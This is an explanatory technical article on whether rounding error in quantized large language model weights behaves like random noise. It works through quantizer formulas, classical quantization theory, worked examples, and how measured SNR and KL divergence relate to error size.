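# Does quantization error in large language models behave like random noise, and does its statistical shape affect accuracy?

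## What is quantization error, and what would it mean for it to be random noise?

Quantization means storing the numbers inside a neural network in fewer bits. A large language model holds billions of these numbers, usually at 16 bits each. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion of them, takes up 350 gigabytes. At 4 bits it would need about a quarter of that. But nearly every number would change a little, because a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values.

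Engineers tend to call quantization error noise. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), an introduction from Qualcomm, describes low bit widths as adding "noise to the network". If the error behaves like random noise, engineers can predict the harm it does from its size alone, without examining individual errors. But it is not obvious that rounding error behaves this way.

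Quantization can apply to a model's weights, its activations, or both. Weights are the parameters that the model learns in training, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate results that the model computes from a particular input, with a new set for each token (a word or a piece of one). Most of the work in a layer is multiplying weights by activations and adding up the products to get each output. W4A16 means that a model has 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means that both are 8-bit.

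### How a quantizer works

A quantizer is a function Q that replaces each value with the nearest entry, or at least a nearby one, from a short list of levels. In a uniform quantizer the levels lie at equal distances, and that distance is the step size, Δ. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, use the simplest version, round-to-nearest (RTN), which for b bits runs as follows:

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

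q = clip(round(w / s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1)

Q(w) = s · q

The scale s is the step size. At 4 bits the divisor is 7 and q is a whole number from −8 to 7. The computer stores q in 4 bits and keeps one copy of s at higher precision. The quantization error is e = Q(w) − w. Some papers use w − Q(w) instead, which only flips the sign. On a uniform grid the error is at most half a step unless clipping occurs. It is zero for a value on a level and largest for one midway between two levels (*Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, 2025).

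If a whole matrix shared one scale, a single large weight would set the step size for millions of others. Quantizers therefore usually give each small group of neighbouring weights its own scale. Khan and colleagues use groups of 64 with a 16-bit scale for each group, so each "4-bit" weight takes 4.25 bits.

The grid above is symmetric around zero. An offset grid runs from the smallest value in the group to the largest, which suits lopsided data. Its step is (max − min)/(2^b − 1), as in the RTN formula in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues, 2024). In Nagel and colleagues' version, the offset is a whole number called the zero-point, which guarantees that zero has an exact level.

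### Four weights by hand

For example, a group might contain four weights, 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04. The largest is 0.70, so the 4-bit symmetric scale is 0.70/7 = 0.10. Dividing the weights by the scale gives 7, −3.3, 1.2 and 0.4, which round to 7, −3, 1 and 0. Multiplying these by the scale gives 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. The errors are 0, +0.03, −0.02 and −0.04.

The usual measure of the errors' size is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the sum of the squared weights divided by the sum of the squared errors. Here that is 0.6149/0.0029, about 212, or 23 decibels. Khan and colleagues measured about 19 decibels for 4-bit RTN on two small Qwen3 models, so the sum of the squared errors was roughly an eightieth of the sum of the squared weights.

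The errors show some structure even with only four weights. The weight 0.70 has no error because the scale was set from it. The weight 0.04 was within half a step of zero, so it rounded to zero, and its error is exactly the negative of the weight. In the smaller of the two Qwen3 models, 4-bit quantization also rounded 15.8% of the weights to zero.

Adding a fifth weight, 2.1, triples the scale for the whole group to 0.30. The original four weights now round to 0.60, −0.30, 0 and 0, with errors of −0.10, +0.03, −0.12 and −0.04. The new weight is an outlier, a value far larger than its neighbours, and it has changed two of the four errors even though the original weights are the same as before.

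A quantizer can instead keep the steps small and clip weights outside its range, setting them to the nearest end of the range. With a scale of 0.08, the highest level is 7 × 0.08 = 0.56, so the weight 0.70 becomes 0.56. That is an error of −0.14, whereas rounding within the range is off by at most half a step, or 0.04. Nagel and colleagues explain that a wider grid clips less but rounds more coarsely.

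### Grids with uneven steps

A floating-point format divides its bits among a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, and its levels are close together near zero and further apart away from it. The standard 4-bit float, E2M1, has the levels 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6 (*BATQuant*, 2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips support two formats built on E2M1. In MXFP4, each block of 32 values shares a power-of-two scale, and in NVFP4, each block of 16 shares a finer 8-bit floating-point scale (*Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!*, 2026).

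The 4 bits of an NF4 value are an index into a table of sixteen numbers between −1 and 1, with no exponent or mantissa, as *Gaussian distributed weights for LLMs* (2026) explains. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) built the table from the quantiles of a normal distribution, reasoning that trained weights are roughly normal. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, where 7.5% of neurons failed a normality test, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The gaps between neighboring entries are under 0.1 near zero and about 0.3 at the ends of the table. To quantize a block of weights, one divides each weight by the block's largest absolute value and picks the nearest table entry, as *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)* (2023) describes.

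Applied to the same four weights, with an exact scale in each case, the three grids give these errors:

| Weight | 4-bit integer | 4-bit float (E2M1) | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.33 | +0.030 | −0.020 | −0.038 |
| 0.12 | −0.020 | −0.003 | −0.007 |
| 0.04 | −0.040 | +0.018 | +0.016 |

The error on −0.33 changes sign from one grid to another. Errors also depend on the scale format. If the float's scale has to be a power of two, it rises from 0.117 to 0.125 and 0.70 becomes 0.75, so even the largest weight has an error.

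Four hand-picked weights are not enough to rank the formats. *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives the expected SNR of each grid for normally distributed values. For blocks with NVFP4-style scales, the integer grid should have the higher SNR when the largest value is less than 2.39 times the root-mean-square (RMS) value. The ratio in the example is about 1.8, yet the float grid does better. This can easily happen in a single block, because the theory describes an average over many blocks.

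### Choosing the levels, and measuring the damage

RTN uses only the weights. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a matrix column by column. After each column, it uses sample data to adjust the remaining weights so that they cancel the error in the layer's output. AWQ (Lin and colleagues) scales up the weights that multiply large activations before rounding, and scales the activations down to match, so that these weights have a smaller relative error.

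The standard measure of damage is perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 11 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Lin and colleagues report a perplexity of 10.86 for the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model at 16 bits. At 3 bits, RTN raises it to 23.54 and AWQ to only 11.39. Both methods use the same bit width and group size, so bit width alone doesn't reliably predict the damage.

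Perplexity responds to any shift in the probability of the correct token, whereas accuracy, the share of test questions that a model gets right, changes only when a shift is large enough to change an answer. In tests by Khan and colleagues, 4-bit RTN lowered Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 49.4% to 35.1% on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%.

### Four claims inside the word "noise"

To say that quantization error behaves like noise is to make at least four claims:

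1. The errors average to zero and have a predictable spread.
2. An error is unrelated to the value it changes.
3. An error is unrelated to the other errors and to the activations it multiplies.
4. Random noise of the same size would do the same damage.

A zero average and a predictable spread are properties of the histogram of errors. The textbook prediction is that errors are spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, with variance Δ²/12. The average absolute error is then a quarter of a step; in the hand-worked group it is 0.0225, or 0.225 of a step. Lin and colleagues use the quarter-step average to derive AWQ. If that average stays the same whatever the weight, then doubling a weight before rounding and halving its activation halves its contribution to the output error. Doubling the most important 1% of channels in OPT-6.7B cut the 3-bit perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. The noise assumption was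 useful here, and it required only that the histogram be approximately right.

The weight and the grid together determine the quantization error exactly, so the error is not strictly independent of the weight. Khan and colleagues call it "a deterministic function of the weights". Across many weights, though, the errors might still be uncorrelated with the values. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue along these lines in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* that, clipping aside, equal steps make the size of the error independent of the size of the value. That is reasonable for weights spread over many steps, but it fails for weights that round to zero, where the error is the weight with its sign reversed. It also fails on float and NF4 grids, which are designed with wider gaps between large values.

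Independence from the activations matters because a layer adds up the errors. If each weight has error eᵢ and is multiplied by activation xᵢ, the output is off by the sum of the products eᵢxᵢ. When the signs of these products are unrelated, most of them cancel and the typical total grows with the square root of their number, rather than with the number itself as it does when the signs match. For 4,096 products of similar size, matching signs make the total about 64 times larger. GPTQ is designed to break this independence by making later errors offset earlier ones.

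Whether quantization error and random noise of the same size do equal damage has to be tested by experiment. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that a 4-bit model is one of many possible perturbations of the original weights of the same size, so a change in behaviour could come from its particular errors or from any perturbation that large. The basic test, matched noise, replaces the real errors with random noise of the same size. Khan and colleagues measured the RMS error in each group of 64 weights and replaced the errors with Gaussian noise of the same RMS. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes such noise as having the same energy "but no dependence on the weight values". The replacement also removes the original histogram and any pattern across weights, so a difference in damage would not show which of these properties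 was responsible.

*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) describes two controls that reuse the real errors and so remove less of their structure. One reverses every sign, and the other shuffles the errors among the weights of a group. For the four weights above, reversal gives 0, −0.03, +0.02 and +0.04, and one possible shuffle gives −0.04, 0, +0.03 and −0.02. The squared errors still add up to 0.0029 in both cases. Shuffling keeps the histogram but breaks the link between each error and its weight. Reversal keeps that link but moves the weights in the opposite direction.

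Whether quantization error looks like random noise doesn't by itself determine how much it harms accuracy. Uniformly distributed errors could do more harm than Gaussian noise if together they moved the weights in a direction where the loss rises steeply. Even errors that depend entirely on the weights could do no more harm than random ones if the model were insensitive to their pattern.

### Random over what?

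Rounding is deterministic, so quantizing the same weights twice with the same settings produces identical errors. Numerical analysts have long known this and used random models anyway. Higham and Mary trace the practice to the beginning of the digital computer era, with von Neumann and Goldstine among the first. Hull and Swenson, quoted in *A New Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, wrote in 1966 that "There is no claim that ordinary rounding and chopping are random processes". They cared whether the model adequately described what happens. Checking that requires specifying what the errors are averaged over.

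For weights, the average can be taken over the many weights of a matrix but not over inputs, because a weight's error is fixed when the model is quantized and is the same for every token. Only the error's effect on the output varies. Suppose the activations for the four weights are 1, 2, 0.5 and 1. The errors then shift the output by 0.06 − 0.01 − 0.04 = +0.01. If the second activation is −2 instead, the same errors shift it by −0.11. The average shift over these two tokens is −0.05, and averaging over more text of the same kind would not remove it. So errors that average to zero across a matrix can still bias a particular output when the activations have a consistent pattern.

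An activation's quantization error changes from token to token because the activation itself changes. The rounding is still deterministic, so running the same text through the same computation gives the same errors. But new inputs fall at new positions between the quantization levels, which makes an average over tokens meaningful. In formats with shared scales, an activation's error can change even when its value doesn't, because a larger neighbouring value has widened the step between levels.

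One can also average over whole models or over repeated draws of artificial noise. Khan and colleagues drew Gaussian noise twice at the 4-bit SNR for Qwen3-0.6B. Accuracy was 38.6% with one draw and 33.4% with the other, compared with 35.1% for real rounding. A noise model thus predicts a range of outcomes, and a quantized model is at best one sample from that range. Two draws are too few to show how wide the range is.

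Malinovskii and colleagues prove an approximate formula for a quantized model's expected perplexity, averaged over randomness in the compression process. Their own method is random because it randomly rotates the weights before rounding them. Plain round-to-nearest (RTN) quantization has no randomness, so its "expected" perplexity is simply the perplexity of the one model it produces.

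## When does rounding error have the statistics of uniform noise?

The classical theory of quantization describes rounding error averaged over many values, such as the weights of a matrix. It covers the first two claims implied by the word "noise", which concern how the errors are distributed and how they relate to the values being rounded. Engineers developed the theory for telephone and control signals, and designers of language-model quantizers still rely on it. *TwinQuant* (2026), a 4-bit method that splits each weight matrix into a product of two thin matrices plus a remainder, assumes that all its quantization errors are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms drop out and a layer's expected squared error becomes a sum of three separate parts. *QBitOpt* (Peters, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2023) chooses a bit width for each layer of an image model by treating rounding error as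 uniform noise with standard deviation Δ/√12. It handles clipping separately because the noise model does not describe it.

### Where Δ²/12 comes from

Bennett (1948), in *Spectra of Quantized Signals*, wanted to know how many levels a telephone system needs to transmit speech as binary code. When a smooth signal passes through many small steps, the error in each step runs along a nearly straight line from one half-step limit to the other. All errors between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 are then equally common. Their density is 1/Δ, their mean is zero, and their mean square is

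E[e²] = (1/Δ) ∫ e² de = (1/Δ) · 2(Δ/2)³/3 = Δ²/12.

Halving the step divides the noise power by four, which raises the SNR by 10 log₁₀ 4, or 6.02 dB. An extra bit roughly halves the step, hence the engineering rule of 6 dB per bit. The gain is larger on a coarse symmetric grid. To set the step, RTN divides the largest weight by 3 at 3 bits and by 7 at 4 bits, so the fourth bit adds 20 log₁₀(7/3), or 7.4 dB.

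Bennett also calculated the full spectrum of the error for a random-noise signal quantized with 16 to 256 levels, and found that the error's total power agreed closely with Δ²/12. He set the signal's RMS value at a quarter of the largest value the quantizer could handle, so with 16 levels the step was about half the RMS value. That is a little coarser than the 4-bit weight grids discussed below.

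### Widrow's condition

Bennett's argument requires the density of the values to be nearly constant across a step. *A Study of Rough Amplitude Quantization by Means of Nyquist Sampling Theory* (Widrow, 1956) made this requirement exact by treating rounding as a form of sampling. Rounding moves all the probability within half a step of a level onto that level. The distribution of the rounded values therefore consists of evenly spaced samples from a smoothed copy of the original density.

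By the sampling theorem, samples completely determine a signal that contains no frequency above half the sampling rate. For a probability density, the characteristic function, φ(u) = E[exp(iux)], takes the place of the spectrum, and 2π/Δ takes the place of the sampling rate. If φ(u) is zero whenever |u| exceeds π/Δ, the rounded values determine the original density. *Statistical Theory of Quantization* (Widrow, Kollár and Liu, 1996) demonstrates this with US census data and closely approximates the age distribution from a histogram with ten-year bins.

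The noise model needs only half as much smoothness. If φ(u) is zero from just below 2π/Δ upwards, three things follow:

- The error is exactly uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2.
- The error is uncorrelated with the value.
- The mean, mean square and all higher moments of the rounded values equal those of the original values plus independent uniform noise.

The error is still a function of the value, and Widrow stresses that the two are "causally related". The theorem guarantees only that certain averages are the same as if the error and the value were independent.

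Sripad and Snyder (1977) found the exact requirement in *A necessary and sufficient condition for quantization errors to be uniform and white*. As Widrow and colleagues state it, the error is uniform if and only if φ(u) is zero at ±2π/Δ, ±4π/Δ, ±6π/Δ and so on. The values of φ(u) between these points don't matter.

A uniform error can still be correlated with the value being rounded. Suppose the values are spread evenly over a single step centred on zero. They meet Sripad and Snyder's condition, so the error is exactly uniform. But every value rounds to zero, so each error is the value with its sign reversed, and the correlation between them is −1.

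### The correlation for normally distributed weights

The characteristic function of a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ is exp(−u²σ²/2), which never reaches zero. Normally distributed weights therefore violate both conditions, and the size of the violations is what matters.

The error can be written as a wave. Between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 it equals −x, and the same pattern repeats in every step, which makes it a sawtooth. A sawtooth is a sum of sine waves:

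e = (Δ/π) Σ ((−1)ᵏ/k) sin(2πkx/Δ), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

For normal x, the average of x·sin(ax) is aσ² exp(−a²σ²/2). Putting a = 2πk/Δ and adding up the terms gives

E[xe] = 2σ² Σ (−1)ᵏ exp(−2π²k²σ²/Δ²).

The exponential in the first term is the characteristic function at 2π/Δ, the first of Sripad and Snyder's points. The same method gives the mean square error:

E[e²] = Δ²/12 + (Δ²/π²) Σ ((−1)ᵏ/k²) exp(−2π²k²σ²/Δ²).

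The corrections depend exponentially on the square of σ/Δ, so they stay negligible over a wide range of step sizes and then grow quickly as the step increases. With Δ = σ, the first exponential is 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. Widrow and colleagues therefore give the rule of thumb that the noise model suits a normal variable as long as the step is no larger than σ. The correlation between error and value is only −0.009 at Δ = 1.8σ, but reaches −0.15 at Δ = 2.6σ.

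### Theory against a real model

Khan and colleagues quantized Qwen3-0.6B with RTN in groups of 64 weights, which allows a direct test. Among 64 normal weights, the largest in absolute value is on average about 2.6σ. That makes the step 0.37σ at 4 bits and 0.87σ at 3. The predicted SNR is then σ² divided by Δ²/12:

- At 4 bits, 12/0.37² is about 87, or 19.4 dB.
- At 3 bits, 12/0.87² is about 16, or 12.0 dB.

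These use the unrounded steps, 2.6σ/7 and 2.6σ/3. The normal distribution also gives the share of weights that round to zero, and the table compares both predictions with the measurements. The 2-bit row uses the full formula for E[e²]. Khan and colleagues did not test 2-bit quantization.

| Bits | Step | SNR, predicted | SNR, measured | Rounded to zero, predicted | Rounded to zero, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
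| 8 | 0.020σ | 44.6 dB | 44.3 dB | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 0.084σ | 32.3 dB | 32.0 dB | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 0.37σ | 19.4 dB | 19.1 dB | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| 3 | 0.87σ | 12.0 dB | 11.8 dB | 33.5% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 2.6σ | 2.8 dB | – | 81% | – |

The predictions use only the group size, the bit width and the assumption that the weights in a group are normally distributed. The measured SNRs are slightly lower than predicted, and the measured shares of zeros are slightly higher. Both differences would occur if the weights had a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution.

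The differences between the SNRs measured at different bit widths test the Δ² law without assuming normality, because the ratio between a group's step sizes at any two bit widths is fixed. Going from 8 bits to 6 reduces the divisor from 127 to 31, which should lower the SNR by 12.2 dB, and the measured drop is 12.3 dB. From 6 bits to 4, the predicted and measured drops are both 12.9 dB. From 4 bits to 3, the predicted drop is 7.4 dB and the measured drop is 7.3 dB.

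The correlation can be close to zero even when a third of the weights round to zero, each with an error exactly opposite to its value, because the other weights offset them. A normal density falls away from the centre, so within any other step more weights lie on the side nearer zero. These round outwards, which gives them an error of the same sign as the weight. At 3 bits, the weights that round to zero contribute −0.0205σ² to E[xe] and the rest contribute +0.0205σ². According to the formula, the two cancel to within 10⁻¹¹σ². The error therefore has almost no linear relation to the weight over the whole group, even though it depends heavily on the weight's value.

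At 2 bits this cancellation fails. The step is 2.6σ, so about 81% of the weights round to zero, too many for the rest to offset, and the correlation reaches −0.15. The histogram is also no longer flat. Errors near zero are about 11% more common than under a uniform distribution, and errors near half a step are about 11% less common. For normal weights in groups of 64, the first two claims therefore hold well at 3 bits or more but fail at 2, if "unrelated" means uncorrelated.

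### What the total energy of the weights reveals

Correlation between error and value also shows up in the total energy of the quantized weights, meaning the sum of their squares. Since Q(x) = x + e,

E[Q(x)²] = E[x²] + 2E[xe] + E[e²].

With independent noise, the middle term is zero, so the noise always adds energy. Khan and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding multiplied the energy of Qwen3-0.6B's weights by 1.0131, and that Gaussian noise of the same size multiplied it by 1.0123. They conclude that rounding does not simply shrink the weights. The tiny difference between the two figures implies that E[xe] is slightly positive, whereas the formula for normally distributed weights gives a negative value far too small to measure.

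Marco and Neuhoff (2005) give a likely explanation in *The validity of the additive noise model for uniform scalar quantizers*. They prove that, for a continuous density that meets some mild conditions, E[xe] becomes negligible relative to E[e²] as the step shrinks. Both quantities appear in the energy equation. A jump in the density anywhere other than at zero can prevent this, however small the step.

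For a uniform distribution, whose density jumps at each end, E[xe] depends on where the ends fall relative to the quantization levels. If the values range from −7Δ to 7Δ, with a level at each end, E[xe] is +Δ²/24, or half the mean square error. If each end is instead midway between two levels, E[xe] is −Δ²/12, so rounding removes energy instead of adding it. The error is exactly uniform in both cases.

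RTN creates such a jump in every group, because it places the outermost level at the largest weight and no weight lies beyond it. Weights in the last half step can only round outwards. If the density at the edge M is f(M), this makes E[xe] approximately M·f(M)·Δ²/12. For a normal density cut off at 2.6σ, M·f(M) is 0.036, so E[xe] should be about 3.6% of the mean square error. Adding twice E[xe] and the error energy of 0.0123 to the original weight energy of 1 gives a predicted total of 1.0132, and the measured total is 1.0131. The edge effect therefore seems to account for nearly all of the departure from independent noise at 4 bits, although the correlation it produces between weight and error is only about +0.004.

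### Errors in neighbouring values

The third claim includes the assumption that errors are unrelated to one another. The sawtooth series can test this as well. If two normal values have the same spread σ and a correlation of ρ, the correlation between their errors is very nearly

(6/π²) Σ (1/k²) exp(−4π²k²(1−ρ)σ²/Δ²).

With Δ = σ, values correlated at 0.9 have errors correlated at only 0.012. At 0.99, the error correlation rises to 0.44, because the two values then typically differ by about a seventh of a step and often round the same way. (Widrow and colleagues give an error correlation of 1% for values correlated at 99%, but this formula gives 1% for values correlated at about 90%.) On the finer 4-bit grid, with Δ = 0.37σ, even values correlated at 0.99 have errors correlated at only 0.035. RTN would therefore give two weights similar errors only if the weights were nearly identical.

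*On the Whiteness of High Resolution Quantization Errors* (2000) proves more generally that when dependent values are quantized separately and their joint distribution is smooth enough, their errors become uncorrelated, though not necessarily independent, as the grid gets finer. In *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems*, Demir and Björnson (2020) simulate a radio receiver with four antennas that pick up overlapping signals. At low resolution, most of the correlations between the antennas' errors were nonzero and some were large, while at high resolution they were almost zero.

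### Grids fitted to the data

All of this applies to evenly spaced levels. A Lloyd–Max quantizer instead places its levels to minimise the mean square error for a known distribution. As *PolarQuant* (2026) explains, each boundary lies midway between two neighbouring levels, and each level is the average of the values that round to it. *PolarQuant* uses such a grid for language-model weights, after a rotation that makes them close to normal. *TurboQuant* (2025) likewise rotates a vector at random and then quantizes each coordinate with an optimal grid.

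The second condition forces the error to be correlated with the value. Since each level is the average of its own values, the errors around it average to zero, which makes the error uncorrelated with the output Q(x). Writing x as Q(x) − e then gives

E[xe] = E[Q(x)e] − E[e²] = −E[e²].

This is true for any distribution and any number of bits. If D is the mean square error as a fraction of σ², the correlation between error and value is −√D. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026) gives D for the normal distribution as 0.117482, 0.034548 and 0.009501 at 2, 3 and 4 bits. The table compares these with the values from the formulas above for RTN in groups of 64, ignoring the small edge effect.

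| Bits | RTN: error / σ² | RTN: correlation | Lloyd–Max: error / σ² | Lloyd–Max: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0115 | about 0 | 0.0095 | −0.097 |
| 3 | 0.0626 | about 0 | 0.0345 | −0.186 |
| 2 | 0.526 | −0.149 | 0.117 | −0.343 |

The grid with the smaller error thus fits the noise model less well, so we can't judge how good a quantizer is by whether its error is correlated.

### Separating shrinkage from noise

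A correlated error can be split into a part that rescales the value and a part that is uncorrelated with it. This is the Bussgang decomposition, which Demir and Björnson trace to a 1952 report by Julian Bussgang:

Q(x) = Bx + η, with B = E[xQ(x)]/E[x²].

The gain B is the slope of the best straight-line fit of output to input, and η is the residual. Although η is uncorrelated with x, it is a function of x. For a Lloyd–Max grid, B equals 1 − D, so the quantizer shrinks the values slightly and adds a residual with variance D(1 − D)σ².

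At 1 bit, the best two levels for a normal variable are ±0.80σ, the averages of its positive and negative values. The gain is then 2/π, or 0.637, and D is 0.363, which matches the figure in *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization*. At 2 bits the gain is 0.883. Dividing the output by 0.883 would remove the shrinkage but raise the mean square error from 0.117σ² to 0.133σ².

Lloyd–Max error is always correlated with the weights, but the correlated part, shrinkage, makes up a fraction D of the error's energy. That fraction is 12% at 2 bits and under 1% at 4 bits.

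Demir and Björnson point out that communications engineers call this decomposition the "additive quantization noise model" when the levels are averages. That model includes the gain B, whereas the additive noise model of Bennett and Widrow implicitly sets B to 1. The difference hardly matters for RTN at 3 bits or more.

### Symmetric and offset grids

Whenever Δ²/12 holds, anything that widens the step increases the error by the square of the widening. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, apply this to the choice between symmetric and offset grids. For weights that run from L to U, an offset grid with n levels has a step of (U − L)/(n − 1). A symmetric grid has to reach M, the larger of |L| and |U|, on both sides, so its step is 2M/(n − 1). The ratio of the steps is

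γ = 2M/(U − L),

and the ratio of the error variances is γ². For weights between −0.8 and 1.2, γ is 2.4/2 = 1.2 and the symmetric grid has 1.44 times the error variance, or 44% more. That costs 1.6 dB, about a quarter of a bit.

Helcig and colleagues base the γ² law on Bennett's approximation, and the law requires only that the density of the weights be nearly constant within each step. Bussgang's decomposition, which splits the quantized value into a scaled input and an uncorrelated remainder, works for any distribution, as Demir and Björnson and *Bussgang revisited* (2024) both explain. Helcig and colleagues reject it because they take it to need normally distributed weights, but normality matters only for a further theorem about correlations with other signals.

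The penalty is larger in practice for two reasons. First, the symmetric RTN formula divides by 7 at 4 bits and so uses 14 intervals, whereas an offset grid has 15. This adds 15% to the error variance and raises the total penalty in the example from 44% to 65%. Second, small groups are lopsided by chance even when the distribution is symmetric. For 64 normal weights, the distance from smallest to largest averages about 4.7σ, while twice the largest absolute value averages 5.2σ. A typical γ is therefore about 1.1, which means roughly a fifth more error.

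Helcig and colleagues compared the two grids on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 4 bits. On the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, answering with only a letter, the original model scored 18.09%, the offset version 15.99% and the symmetric version 14.92%. The offset version's higher score than the symmetric version's is consistent with the law, but the benchmark measures accuracy rather than error variance, so the result does not test the law's squared term.

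The law alone cannot explain another of their results. They searched for the lowest average bit width at which the quantized model's next-token probabilities still overlapped the original's by 99%, and found it to be 5.5 bits with offset grids and 7.0 with symmetric ones. As long as the weights include both signs, γ cannot exceed 2, so the symmetric grid's wider step can account for at most one bit of this 1.5-bit difference. Part of the remaining half bit may come from the search, which could not give any layer more than 8 bits.

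## If the error were noise, how much accuracy would a given amount cost?

The formula Δ²/12 gives the size of the error but not the harm it does. To estimate the harm, one can treat the model's loss (its average negative log-probability for the correct token) as a smooth function of the weights, and expand it around their original values. For a set of errors e, one per weight,

L(w + e) − L(w) ≈ gᵀe + ½ eᵀHe.

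The gradient g is the vector of slopes of the loss along each weight. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the weights change. The term eᵀHe is the sum of Hᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ over all pairs of weights, including each weight paired with itself.

Suppose the errors have mean zero and variance σ² and are uncorrelated with one another. Then gᵀe averages to zero, and so does every product eᵢeⱼ of two different errors. Only the squares remain, each with an average of σ²:

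E[L(w + e)] − L(w) ≈ ½σ² tr(H).

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. The average damage depends on the errors only through their variance, so uniform, Gaussian and two-valued (±σ) errors with the same variance should do the same damage on average, and halving the step should cut it to a quarter. The distribution's shape affects only how much the damage varies from one draw to the next. For example, if H is diagonal, the variance of the quadratic term is 2.5 times as large for Gaussian errors as for uniform ones.

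In any single draw, gᵀe is not zero, and its typical size is σ times the length of g. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the same expansion for quantization and fine-tuning, and drop this term because long pretraining makes the gradient small. Measuring damage by KL divergence, which compares the quantized model's next-token probabilities with the original's, makes the term exactly zero. KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and is never negative, so its gradient at the original weights is zero.

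### Steep and flat directions

Errors of the same size can raise the loss by very different amounts, depending on which weights they affect. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 100 along one and 1 along the other, zero gradient, and zero off-diagonal entries in the Hessian. An error of 0.1 in the steep weight raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, while the same error in the flat weight raises it by 0.005. Since perplexity is the exponential of the loss, a perplexity of 10 would rise to 16.5 with the error in the steep weight and 10.05 with the error in the flat one. Random noise with the same average squared length, 0.01, would raise the loss by about 0.25 on average.

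A steep direction can combine several weights. If both weights multiply nearly the same activation, the output depends mainly on their sum. A Hessian with 50.5 on the diagonal and 49.5 off it has this property. Errors of +0.07 and +0.07 now raise the loss by 0.49, but errors of +0.07 and −0.07 raise it by only 0.005, because their effects on the output nearly cancel. The trace is still 101, so the average over random signs is again about 0.25. A quantizer that can choose the signs, as GPTQ in effect does, can therefore raise the loss much less than random noise of the same size.

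### The linearity theorem

Malinovskii and colleagues derive their approximate formula for perplexity from this kind of expansion. They measure the error in each layer l by t_l², the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared weights. This is the reciprocal of the SNR. The formula is

PPL(Ŵ) ≈ PPL(W) + Σ α_l t_l²,

where W and Ŵ are the original and quantized weights and PPL(Ŵ) is an average over any randomness in the quantizer. The coefficient α_l expresses how sensitive the model is to errors in layer l. The name "linearity theorem" refers to t_l², since perplexity rises in proportion to the squared error.

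The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. The original weights are at a local minimum of perplexity, which removes the gradient term. A quantizer whose errors average to zero does not need this.
2. Perplexity is three times continuously differentiable near those weights, so the terms beyond the quadratic one are small when the error is small.
3. Within each layer, the Hessian is approximately a constant h_l times the identity matrix, and the entries linking different layers are negligible.

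Together they reduce eᵀHe to a sum over layers of h_l times the layer's squared error. The coefficient is then α_l = ½h_l‖W_l‖², where ‖W_l‖² is the sum of the layer's squared weights.

Malinovskii and colleagues estimate α_l by experiment, without computing h_l. They add Gaussian noise of a chosen relative size t to one layer, leave the others intact, and record the rise in perplexity. They do this at 15 noise levels and fit a straight line through the origin to the rise as a function of t², with slope α_l. They then repeat the procedure for the next layer. No quantization takes place, so each α_l measures how strongly random noise in that layer raises perplexity.

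To test the formula, they quantized every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to the same bit width with their own method, which combines random rotation with grids that minimise the squared error. The predicted and measured perplexities were close above 3 bits and diverged below that.

The results also give a rough estimate of how much noise raises perplexity. With a one-dimensional grid of 16 levels, perplexity on the WikiText-2 test rose by 0.535, from 5.607 to 6.142. The best 16-level grid for normally distributed values has t² = 0.0095, so the α_l must add up to about 0.535/0.0095, or 56. For this model, error energy equal to 1% of the weights' energy in every layer therefore raises perplexity by about 0.56 points.

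The coefficients help decide which layers should get more bits. At an average of 3.25 bits, choosing each layer's bit width to minimise Σ α_l t_l² gave a perplexity of 6.359, compared with 7.110 for a uniform bit width on two-dimensional grids. Malinovskii and colleagues also fitted the coefficients using KL divergence on random tokens instead of perplexity on real text, and the result was nearly as good, at 6.388.

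### Does damage grow with the square of the step?

Measurements by Helcig and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct allow a more direct check. They quantized all layers to the same bit width b with offset grids, whose step is proportional to 1/(2^b − 1). If damage is proportional to the squared step, the KL divergence at 4 bits should determine the KL divergence at every other width.

| Bits | KL divergence, measured | KL divergence, predicted from 4 bits |
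|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0277 | – |
| 5 | 0.0068 | 0.0065 |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

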